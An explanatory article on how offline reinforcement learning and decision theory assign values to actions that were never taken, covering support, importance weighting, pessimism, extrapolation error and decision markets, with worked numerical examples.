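# Evaluating actions an agent never takes in offline learning and decision theory

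## Two ways an action can go untried

An action is untried if nobody has recorded an outcome for it, or if an agent gives zero probability to taking it. The first case arises in offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that derives rules for choosing actions from a fixed set of past records, which may not include every option. The second arises in decision theory, the philosophical and mathematical study of rational choice, when an agent already knows what it will do and so gives every other option probability zero. Both fields have to assign values to untried actions, because nobody can call a choice the best without some view of the alternatives.

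### Policies, values and records

An agent is whatever does the choosing, such as a doctor, a company or a program. It faces a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always prescribe drug A to patients over 60" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin".

The value of an action is its expected reward, which is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. The value of a policy is the average of its actions' values, weighted by how often the policy picks them. When one choice leads to the next, as in a course of treatment, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) defines value as the expected total of the rewards, with later rewards discounted. Most of the difficulty with untried actions already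 arises with single choices.

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent tries something, sees the reward, adjusts its policy and tries again. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as an example. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to experiment on patients, but hospitals hold treatment histories that show what physicians chose. The physicians' way of choosing is the logging policy, the policy that produced the dataset (many papers call it the behavior policy). The target policy is the one whose value the analyst wants to estimate or improve from the data.

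If the target and logging policies were the same, averaging the recorded rewards would be enough to evaluate the target policy. A useful target policy acts differently from the logging policy, so Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering counterfactual queries. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if an agent took an action it does not in fact take.

How much the records help with such a query depends on support, the set of actions to which a policy gives a probability above zero. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) say that a logging policy has full support for a target policy when, in every situation, it gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. Actions outside the logging policy's support are unsupported, and Sachdeva and colleagues call them blind spots. They are common. For example,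 a film service with a large catalog may give most of its titles zero probability of being shown to a given user. An online learner can repair this by exploring, but Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner is limited to the logging policy's coverage.

Other people's records can mislead even about actions that they contain. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of an athlete who knows about their own injury and a coach who learns from match records without knowing about it. An injured player shoots less often and also scores less often when shooting, so the coach will misjudge how many goals would come from ordering more shots. This problem is separate from missing support, and it helps to set it aside when studying untried actions.

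### A log of 100 choices

Suppose a log holds 100 choices between two actions, all from the same situation. "Left" always pays 5. "Right" pays 0 or 20 with equal chance, so its value is 10. The logging policy picked right at random with probability 0.02 each time, so no hidden factor influenced both the choices and the payoffs. The logging policy's value was 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.1. An analyst who sees only the log would like to learn that always going right has value 10.

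On average, such a log contains right twice, but the chance that it contains none is 0.98 to the 100th power, about 13%. A log that does contain right may still never show it paying. Each record has a 0.01 probability of showing right pay 20, so in about 37% of all logs (0.99 to the 100th power), the analyst sees no sign that right ever pays anything.

In the harder version of the example, the logging probability of right is 0, and the log consists of 100 lefts, each with a reward of 5. A longer log would not help to evaluate right, because even a million logged choices would include no rights. When the probability is 0.02, by contrast, a log of 228 choices is enough to bring the chance of seeing no right below 1%.

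In practice, analysts often set the threshold for support above zero. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026), which concerns medical treatment strategies, treats a patient history as unsupported when the relevant treatment probability falls below a chosen threshold. For those histories, the estimate relies on an assumed mechanism. Raising the threshold reduces noise from rare records but increases reliance on the mechanism. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a threshold to the dataset itself. An action has support in a situation if its share of the recorded choices there exceeds some small number. If a log records right twice in 100 choices, right has support at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.05. If support is judged instead by the logging policy's actual probabilities, right at 0.02 has support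 in every log, even the 13% in which it is never tried.

### Two worlds behind one log

In the harder version, right never had a chance to appear in the log. Imagine one world where right pays 10 on average and another where it loses a million. Both worlds produce the log of 100 lefts with probability 1. Using Bayes' rule, an analyst multiplies the prior odds between the two worlds by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. That ratio is 1, so the odds don't change, however long the log is. For any estimate of right's value and any margin of error, some world produces the same log but has a true value that differs from the estimate by more than that margin.

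The statistical literature makes the same point. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on estimating the value of policies from logged data, notes that the data "contain no information about rewards in unsupported regions". Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, make the argument precise by splitting the value of a target policy into the part that comes from where the logging policy has support and the part that comes from where it has none. Enough data will determine the supported part, but the unsupported part is unidentified, which means that many probability distributions fit all the observed data and still give it different values. Khan and colleagues therefore report a range instead of a single number, and the width of the range depends on the analyst's assumptions.

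The simplest assumption is that rewards have known limits, say 0 and 20. Always going left has a value of 5, so a target policy that goes right half the time gets 2.5 from left and between 0 and 10 from right, for a total value between 2.5 and 12.5. The value of always going right could be anywhere from 0 to 20, which is no narrower than the assumed limits. Both ranges include 5, so the analyst cannot tell from the limits alone whether to switch from always going left.

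Khan and colleagues get narrower ranges by assuming smoothness, meaning that the average outcome can change only at some maximum rate as the features of a case change. Suppose patients aged 60 took a drug and scored 10 on average, and the analyst assumes a change of at most half a point per year of age. Patients aged 70, who never received the drug, would then have averaged between 5 and 15 on it. This method works only if the action appears somewhere in the records. The log of 100 choices covers a single situation in which right was never chosen, so there is no neighboring case to use. The maximum rate is also an assumption about cases missing from the records, and Khan and colleagues suggest varying it to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

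Learning from logs can still work. Steier reports the general result that, when coverage of the target policy fails completely, reliable improvement in offline reinforcement learning is impossible *without further assumptions*. Any method that assigns a value to the action "right" therefore relies on such an assumption, whether or not it is stated.

### Certain not to take it

An agent can face a version of this problem without a log. Suppose the agent is certain that it will go left. Decision theorists compare left and right using utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome and serve the same role as rewards. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

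EDT has trouble here because it uses conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the probability of a state S given an act A as P(S and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. If the agent is certain of going left, P(right) is 0 and so is the probability of going right and receiving 20, so the formula gives 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as an obstacle for agents that reason about themselves as part of the world, since an agent with enough self-knowledge knows its own choice. Its main illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars can get the choice wrong if it is certain it will take the 5.

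The two-worlds argument carries over almost unchanged. Let v be the expected utility of going right. The agent's overall expected utility must equal the average over its actions, weighted by their probabilities, which is 1 × 5 + 0 × v = 5. This equation holds whether v is 10 or minus a million. Everything the agent assigns positive probability is compatible with every value of v. The expected reward in the harder log satisfies the same equation, with the logging policy's probabilities in place of the agent's.

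Some versions of CDT have the same problem. Of those described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis's weights hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the act by their unconditional probabilities, so it never divides by P(A). Brian Skyrms's uses a probability conditional on the act together with background facts, which again means dividing by zero when P(A) is zero. Even on Lewis's version, the agent needs some opinion about what going right would bring about, and watching itself go left may never test that opinion.

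Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that a deliberating agent can be in this position, because they hold that one cannot rationally assign probabilities to one's own options while deciding. Alan Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He argues that a diner who is still choosing can judge red wine more likely than red wine followed by port, and either of them more likely than a shot of petrol. Similarly, someone torn between two job offers becomes more likely to accept one when the dean raises the salary. Hájek also points out that the ratio formula breaks down when the probabilities in it are undefined, so it fails for an agent who assigns no probability to going right, just as it does for one who assigns probability zero.

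A weaker view forbids only certainty, and lets a deliberating agent hold any probability strictly between 0 and 1. This would avoid dividing by zero, but it doesn't settle how small the probability should be or what the agent should expect on the rare occasion when it goes right. It also requires agents to avoid certainty, which a program may fail to do if it can work out its own output from its source code.

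The remedies differ between the two cases. Anyone can at least partly fill a gap in someone else's records by going right and recording the payoff. But an agent that is certain it will go left, and is correct about that, never goes right. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that mistakenly assigns an action a low value can therefore miss the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

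An action's absence from the records can also lead to a policy that never chooses it. Ni and colleagues warn that when offline training pushes an action's probability close to zero, the action may be hard to recover later, even if further experience would have shown it to be good. If the analyst in the log example responds to the 100 lefts by deploying a policy that never goes right, the next log will contain no rights either.

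### What to ask of a method

The first question about any method is what value it gives the untried action. In the log example, the true value of "right" is 10, and a method might return 10, 0, a range, or no number.

It is less obvious whether the value is a belief or only a rule for choosing. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an unstudied drug need not think it is harmful. Similarly, a score of 0 for right can mean "going right yields 0 on average" or "do not pick right on this evidence". Ni and colleagues insist on this difference, saying that missing data about an action reflect uncertainty and are not evidence of poor value. If someone offered to sell a single recorded outcome of going right, an analyst convinced that right yields 0 would have no reason to buy it, but one who uses the 0 as a precaution might pay a good deal.

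If the method sets the value of going right too low and the agent avoids going right as a result, experience can correct the value only if something else makes the agent go right.

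## Importance weighting: reusing the outcomes of actions that were taken

The most direct way to evaluate a policy from records of another policy's choices is to weight each record by how much more or less often the target policy would have made the same choice. Statisticians call this importance weighting, importance sampling or inverse propensity scoring. It doesn't require a model of how actions lead to rewards, but it does require support, which means that the policy that produced the records must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take.

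### The estimate for a single choice

The importance weight of an action is the target policy's probability of taking it divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. The analyst multiplies each recorded reward by the weight of the recorded action, then averages over the whole log:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum over all records of [π(a) / μ(a)] × r

Here n is the number of records, a and r are the action and reward in a record, π is the target policy and μ is the logging policy.

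This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. Let q(a) be the value of action a. The logging policy takes a with probability μ(a), and a record of a contributes [π(a) / μ(a)] × q(a) on average. The average contribution of a record is therefore the sum over actions of μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × q(a). The μ(a) terms cancel, leaving the sum of π(a) × q(a), which is the value of the target policy. The cancellation works only where μ(a) is above zero, so if the target policy takes an action that the logging policy never takes, the sum is missing that action's π(a) × q(a).

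Interpreting the answer as causal also requires assumptions beyond the algebra. Rawat (2026) lists them in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, including that the recorded reward is the one the recorded action produces. The log of 100 choices satisfies these assumptions by construction, because the logging policy picked at random.

In that log, left gives a reward of 5, right gives 0 or 20 with equal chance, and the logging policy chose right with probability 0.02. For the target policy "always right", the weight is 1/0.02 = 50 for right and 0 for left. A record with a reward of 20 therefore contributes 50 × 20 = 1,000, and every other record contributes 0. A record has a 0.01 probability of showing a reward of 20, so the expected contribution is 10, the target policy's true value. The variance of one contribution is 0.01 × 1,000² − 10² = 9,900, so its standard deviation is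 about 99.5. Averaging 100 records divides this by 10 and gives a standard error of about 9.95.

The estimate is too noisy to be useful. It is always 10 times the number of records in which going right gave a reward of 20. It is 0 in about 37% of logs and 30 or more in about 8%, although the reward for going right is never more than 20. Cutting the standard error to 1 would take 9,900 logged choices. Someone who could choose to go right could get the same precision from 100 tries.

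No formula removes this problem in general. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a proof that importance weighting has the best possible worst-case error when there are many situations and the analyst assumes nothing about average rewards. To do better, the analyst has to make some assumption or accept some bias.

### Less noise, at a price

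Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 10, a record of right with a reward of 20 contributes 200 instead of 1,000. The standard error falls from 9.95 to 1.99, but the average estimate falls from 10 to 2. The typical error, counting both noise and bias, falls to about 8.2. Yet the clipped estimate now usually ranks left, which is worth 5, above right, so an analyst who only wants to know which action is better may be worse off. The bias is downward here because the rewards are positive. If they were all negative, clipping would make rarely tried actions look too good.

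Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. For "always right", the estimate is then the average payoff of the recorded rights, so it always lies between 0 and 20. Among logs that contain at least one right, its standard deviation is about 7.6. In more complicated problems, self-normalization introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. In this one, the drawback is that the 13% of logs with no rights give no estimate.

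A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's guess at the value of each action and uses the weighted records only to correct the guess:

estimate = the guessed value of the target policy + the average of [π(a) / μ(a)] × (r − the guess for a)

Suppose the model predicts a payoff of 8 for right. A record of right with a payoff of 20 adds a correction of 50 × 12 = 600, and one with a payoff of 0 adds 50 × (−8) = −400. Each kind of record has probability 0.01, so the correction averages 6 − 4 = 2 and the estimate averages 8 + 2 = 10. The standard error is about 7.2. It would still be about 7.1 if the model predicted the true average of 10, because right's payoffs vary so much.

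The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the guesses or the logging probabilities are correct. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the logging policy went right with probability 0.04. The weight becomes 25, and the plain estimate for right averages 5, which ties with left. The doubly robust estimate with a guess of 8 averages 9. If both the guess and the probability are wrong, the errors may not cancel.

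### Sequences

When one choice leads to the next, the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. Under the example's logging policy, three rights in a row have a weight of 50³ = 125,000 and occur in only one of every 125,000 three-step sequences.

Jiang and Xie bound the error of the estimate by a quantity proportional to the square root of Cᴴ/n, where C is the largest weight at any single step, H is the number of steps and n is the number of sequences. The variance can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the product of the weights is at most about 2.7 if C is 1.01, but it can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, if C is 2. Long sequences are manageable only when the target policy stays very close to the logging policy.

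Jiang and Xie show how wasteful this is with a problem in which the same situation recurs at every step and the logging policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. A log of 1,000 sequences of 20 steps contains about 10,000 records of each action, which is plenty for learning what each is worth. But a policy that always takes the same action matches a logged sequence only about once in a million, so the plain estimate of its value will almost certainly be 0, even when rewards are positive.

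Fitted Q evaluation avoids the waste by learning a value for each action in each situation. It repeatedly fits a model to the recorded reward plus the model's current estimate of the rewards that will follow. The records then have to cover the situations and actions that arise under the target policy, but not whole sequences of them. But the analyst has to assume that the description of a situation includes everything relevant to what happens next, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the values.

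Practitioners often weight single steps instead of whole sequences. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a policy for choosing which puzzles to show players. Its sequences run to 256 steps, so the researchers weighted one step at a time and clipped each weight to between 0.1 and 10. One-step weights correct for the current choice but not for how different earlier choices would have changed the player. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) likewise treats each turn of a conversation as a separate decision, and explicitly does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

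A common warning sign is a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. If the log of 100 choices contains only two choices of "right", the effective sample size for "always right" is 2, or 2% of the log. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which applies offline learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, the figure was 0.21%, and the researchers ruled out importance weighting. Using the learned values directly was no better, since over about 450 runs they were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation. Even fitted Q evaluation showed a small improvement, which the researchers attribute in their title to confounding.

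### When the logging probability is zero

In the harder version of the example, the logging policy never goes right. The formulas then give these results for "always right":

| Estimator | Average at logging probability 0.02 | Standard error | Result at logging probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 9.95 | 0 |
| Clipped at 10 | 2 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Self-normalized | 10, in logs with a right | 7.6 | 0/0 |
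| Doubly robust, guess of 8 | 10 | 7.2 | 8 |

The plain estimate for right is 0 whatever the rewards are, because every record is a left and has weight 0. The choice between the actions therefore depends on where the reward scale starts. On the original scale, left scores 5 and right scores 0, so the analyst stays with left. If 20 is subtracted from every reward, so that each one measures the shortfall from the best possible payoff, left scores −15 and right still scores 0. The analyst then switches to right, even though the two actions are the same as before.

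Sachdeva and colleagues describe the plain estimate as filling in a reward of 0 for every unsupported action. In their tests, policies trained with plain importance weighting became much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Neither clipping nor a longer log helps, because the error comes from bias rather than noise.

Self-normalization removes the dependence on where the reward scale puts zero. It divides the weighted total reward by the total weight, so adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate, provided the estimate is defined. If the agent never goes right in the log, both totals for going right are 0 and the estimate is 0/0. A conditional expectation has the same form, so an agent that is certain to go left also gets 0/0 for going right.

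The doubly robust estimate is 8, exactly the model's guess, because there are no records of right to correct it. If the model had guessed 80, the estimate would have been 80. The estimator is called doubly robust because it tolerates errors in either the outcome model or the action probabilities, but this protection does not extend to unsupported actions.

### Bounds and remedies

If rewards have known limits, an analyst can replace the arbitrary 0 with the lowest and highest possible rewards. Let D be the total probability that the target policy gives to unsupported actions. The bias formula of Sachdeva and colleagues implies that, apart from sampling noise, the true value is at least the plain estimate plus D times the lowest possible reward, and at most the plain estimate plus D times the highest. Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for treatments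 whose outcomes nobody observed. The bounds shift with the reward scale, so the change of units that reversed the earlier verdict doesn't affect comparisons based on them.

Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges with smoothness assumptions, which can sometimes settle a choice. Suppose a second log covers a neighboring situation, one unit away on some measured scale, in which right averaged 9 over many tries. If right's value changes by at most 3 per unit, it lies between 6 and 12 in the first situation, and right beats left. If the limit is 5 per unit, the range is 4 to 14, and either action could be better. The conclusion changes at a limit of 4, so the analyst only has to judge whether a change that steep is plausible.

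Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for learning a policy when support is missing:

- **Restricting the actions** removes every unsupported action and shares its probability among the others. In the harder log, this leaves only left.
- **Extrapolating the rewards** fills the gap with a number. It can be the lowest possible reward, a form of pessimism, or a prediction from a model fitted to the supported actions.
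- **Restricting the policies** allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability. With rewards between 0 and 20 and a limit of 0.1, missing support can throw the plain estimate off by at most 2.

The limit in the last remedy is easy to check, because the average importance weight in a log equals 1 − D, apart from sampling noise. In the harder log, all the weights for "always right" are 0, so D is 1. Enforcing the limit is equivalent to adding a constant to all the rewards. That constant made the plain estimate's result arbitrary, but here the analyst can adjust it to control how often the learned policy takes unsupported actions.

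The researchers tested these remedies on image-classification and credit-card data with known correct answers. They created gaps by setting any logging probability below 0.01 to zero. Restricting the actions worked poorly, probably because it often removed the best one. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. When the researchers hid input features from the prediction model, the doubly robust results got much worse. Policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no such model, so the researchers recommend it. It limits how much the analyst can lose by not knowing what an untried action is worth, but it does not estimate that worth.

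In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) take another option, which is to use the log for supported actions and try only the unsupported ones online.

### How well offline estimates predict real results

Recent tests show that offline evaluation can work well near the logged actions, and that it gets worse quickly further away.

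Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers who seem most likely to respond to an offer. Li kept every logging probability at or above 0.02, so no weight exceeded 50, the weight in the example above. Plain importance weighting still failed often. When the logging policy used the same scores as the target policy, the estimate was off by more than 10% in 8% of test cases. When it used unrelated scores, the figure was 32%. (Both figures come from the setting in which the logging policy was least random.)

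Those tests used the exact logging probabilities. Analysts often have to estimate them, and when Li did so, the plain estimate's overall failure rate rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the method. The doubly robust estimate hardly changed. Li created the logs artificially and warns that the logging policy was unusually hard to reconstruct, so these figures are close to a worst case.

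Li also tested whether effective sample size indicates when an estimate is unreliable. It distinguished risky logging arrangements from safe ones fairly well, but was much less useful for deciding which of several candidate policies to trust on a single log, which is the question an analyst usually has. With the crudest estimate of the logging probabilities, a single average for everyone, the pattern reversed, and the highest effective sample sizes went with the largest errors.

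The best evidence from a working business comes from a study that used a learned model of outcomes instead of importance weights. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the bonuses that a ByteDance platform pays people for watching advertisements. They scored policies offline and then ran four live tests, each reaching more than 10 million users. The live results matched the offline ranking. For example, a policy that scored higher offline raised net profit by 8.0%, and two with similar scores showed no significant difference. But there were only four tests, and the training method kept the policies close to the logged bonuses. To test the scoring model on bonuses unlike those in its training data, the researchers trained it on only the middle of the bonus range. Its error in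 predicting revenue was 30% for bonuses within that middle range and 99% for bonuses outside it.

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods cannot reliably estimate from offline data alone how a policy will perform when first deployed. They instead train a set of models that all fit the data, run the policy in each, and report the median result and the spread. On simulated robot-control tasks, this method's average error was less than a quarter of fitted Q evaluation's. The spread is a useful sign of uncertainty, but where there are no data, it reflects how the researchers set up the models before training.

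Several estimators can agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic while keeping the shared assumptions in mind. In the harder log, the plain estimate, the clipped estimate and the lowest-reward extrapolation all give the action "right" a value of 0, but its true value is 10.

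When a live test is possible, importance weights can make it more efficient. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) compares two policies, each running on its own random group of users. When the policies would often make the same choice, records from one group help evaluate the other policy. If they have no useful overlap, the method uses the ordinary difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

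### Paying for forecasts about actions nobody takes

A decision maker with no records of an action can ask people who may know more. Paying them for accuracy is difficult because nobody can check a forecast about an action the decision maker doesn't take.

The standard way to pay for ordinary forecasts is a strictly proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most only by reporting the probabilities they believe. A prediction market applies such a rule to a series of forecasters and pays each for improving on the previous forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed extending this to decision markets, in which forecasters predict the results of every available action, the decision maker takes the action that looks best, and the market cancels payments for forecasts about the other actions.

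Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show how this rewards lying in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company is choosing between solar and wind. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the forecaster reports both beliefs truthfully, the company picks wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because the forecast for wind has not improved. If the forecaster tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

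Importance weighting solves this problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, has the decision maker choose at random, giving every action a nonzero probability, and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company picks the better-looking investment with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.02. An honest forecaster now has a 0.02 chance of a payment 50 times as large for the solar correction, so they expect 0.02 × 50 × 2/9 = 2/9. Lying about wind no longer raises this amount, and it adds an expected loss of 0.32 from the wind forecast.

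Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best unless every action has a positive probability of being taken. The reasoning is the same as in the two-worlds argument, with payments in place of data. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the company will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

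Making the random choice extremely rare does not solve the company's problem. At a probability of 0.001, the company must multiply payments by 1,000, and its largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The result also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment, have no stake in which action the company takes, and consider each forecast on its own. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same mechanism to machine learning, with learning programs as the forecasters.

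Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries to avoid the random choice by making forecasters compete. Suppose action A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. A common rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a single forecaster is honest about both actions, the decision maker takes A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. The forecaster can raise this to −0.56 by claiming that A's chance is only 0.2, because the decision maker then takes B, whose outcome is easier to predict.

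With a second forecaster, we can pay each one their own score minus the other's. The decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. If one forecaster claims 0.2 for A and the other is honest, the decision maker still takes A, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.22 to the other. If both claim 0.2, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the choice toward a more predictable action, because that helps both forecasters equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster can profit from changing), the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment can achieve this result.

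The forecasts for B are less constrained, because the decision maker never takes B. If one forecaster put B's chance below about 0.08, the other would have a reason to exaggerate it, get B chosen and win the comparison. Between about 0.08 and 0.5, a false forecast carries no penalty. Competition therefore identifies the best action but leaves a wide range of possible reports about the other action, much as bounds do for an analyst.

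Hudson offers two ways to get strict honesty about more actions. The decision maker can randomize only among actions they would be willing to take, or they can take any action on which the forecasts differ. The second rule needs no randomness when everyone knows the true probabilities, but if the forecasters make even small errors, it picks an action regardless of how good it is.

In simulations with eight actions, forecasting programs trained on the competitive rule became more accurate about all eight, while ordinary training eventually made the forecasts worse overall. In the main tests, the decision maker had some chance of taking any action, but Hudson saw no major change when it chose only among actions with above-median expected utility. The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for an action nobody has tried, because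 forecasters who shared the same mistaken view of it would all score zero and have no incentive to change their forecasts.

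## Pessimism: ranking actions by the worst the data allow

A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. An online learner can correct the mistake because it takes the action and sees a lower reward than expected, but an offline learner gets no such feedback. Pessimism addresses this problem by ranking actions by a lower bound on their value. An action with few records therefore needs a much higher average reward to rank first, and an action with no records gets the lowest value the analyst considers possible.

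### How one bad guess spreads

Q-learning is a standard way to learn from sequences of choices. Like fitted Q evaluation, it estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s from the recorded reward r and the estimated rewards that follow. But it assumes that the best-looking action comes next, so it moves Q(s, a) toward this target, where s′ is the next situation:

target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

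Here γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action available in the next situation, including actions that were never taken there in the log. A neural network still estimates values for those actions, and taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high.

Suppose the agent must first choose between "stop", which gives a reward of 12, and "continue", which gives no reward and leads to the choice between left and right. Right is worth 10, so stopping is better. If the log contains no examples of right and the network estimates its value at 18, the target for continuing is also 18 (ignoring discounting), and the learner continues. The error in the value of an untried action has spread to an action that the log may contain thousands of times. More records of continuing won't help, because each gets the same target of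 18.

Loops make this worse. Suppose going left gives a reward of 5 and returns to the same situation, and γ is 0.9. Going left forever is then worth 50. If the network's estimate for right is always 5% above its estimate for left, the target for left is 5 + 0.9 × 1.05 × Q(left), and the estimate for left settles at about 91. If the estimate for right is always 20% above, Q(left) is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 at each update, and the estimate grows without limit.

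Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how much damage it does. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, and DDPG, an algorithm that adapts Q-learning to continuous actions such as joint torques. They trained offline agents on three kinds of data:

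- **Broad data:** everything another DDPG agent experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions.
- **Shared data:** the growing record of an online agent that trained at the same time, on the same data, with the same algorithm.
- **Expert data:** a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had supplied the data. With shared data, the gap was large in every trial, although the two agents differed only in which of them had chosen the actions. With expert data, the offline agent soon began taking actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Even with broad data, its value estimates were still unstable.

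These experiments tested an algorithm with no protection against the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures on Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than both the logging policy and a standard online learner. The algorithms that did best also had stable value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, a form of behavior regularization, keeps the agent's actions close to the logged ones, whereas pessimism changes the value estimates.

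### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Picking the highest average can fail even without neural networks or sequences. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a choice in which the best action always pays 1/2 and every other action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If the log shows 20 of the inferior actions once each, at least one of them will have paid 1 with probability 99.7%. Picking the highest average then means choosing an inferior action and halving the expected reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every log size from 500 records up, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the logging policy's choices, but picking the highest average still loses nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

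Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute such failures to a spurious correlation. Each action's average may be unbiased, but the same data determine both the errors in the averages and which action is chosen, so the chosen action's average is likely to be too high.

The lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the action with the highest result:

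score of a = average recorded reward of a − b(a)

The penalty b(a) shrinks as the data include more records of action a. A common choice of penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent rewards within a range of width R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is no lower than the recorded average minus R × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). For rewards between 0 and 20 and a 95% bound, the penalty is about 24.5/√n.

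Suppose the two records of right in the log of 100 choices average 10. Right's penalty is 17.3, which would take its score below 0, so the analyst clips the score at 0, the lowest possible reward. Left has 98 records and a penalty of 2.5. The table also shows results for logs of the same length in which right was chosen a different number of times.

| Records of left | Records of right | Score of left | Score of right | Choice |
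|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | Left |
| 98 | 2, averaging 10 | 2.5 | 0 | Left |
| 90 | 10, five of them paying 20 | 2.4 | 2.3 | Left |
| 88 | 12, six of them paying 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Right |

Ten records of right are slightly too few for the rule to prefer it, but twelve are enough. If the logging policy went right 2% of the time, the rule would prefer right only after about 900 choices, assuming that right's recorded average stayed at 10.

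In the log with no records of right, pessimism gives right a score of 0, as plain importance weighting does. Subtracting 20 from every reward reversed the choice under importance weighting, but it doesn't change the pessimistic choice. Left's score falls to about −17.4 and right's to −20, the new lowest possible reward, so the rule still picks left. The choice does depend on the analyst's assumption about the lowest reward. If the analyst knew from another source that right never yields a reward below 6, the rule would pick right even with no record of it.

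Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, so it penalizes left as if its payoff might vary between 0 and 20, although it was 5 in all 98 records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* describes such penalties as overly pessimistic and recommends ones that depend on the variance. These would raise left's score and make it harder for right to outrank it.

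### Why only the comparison policy needs data

Suppose that every penalty is at least as large as the error in the average it applies to. Let a be the action the rule chooses, and let c be any other action with which we want to compare it. Then:

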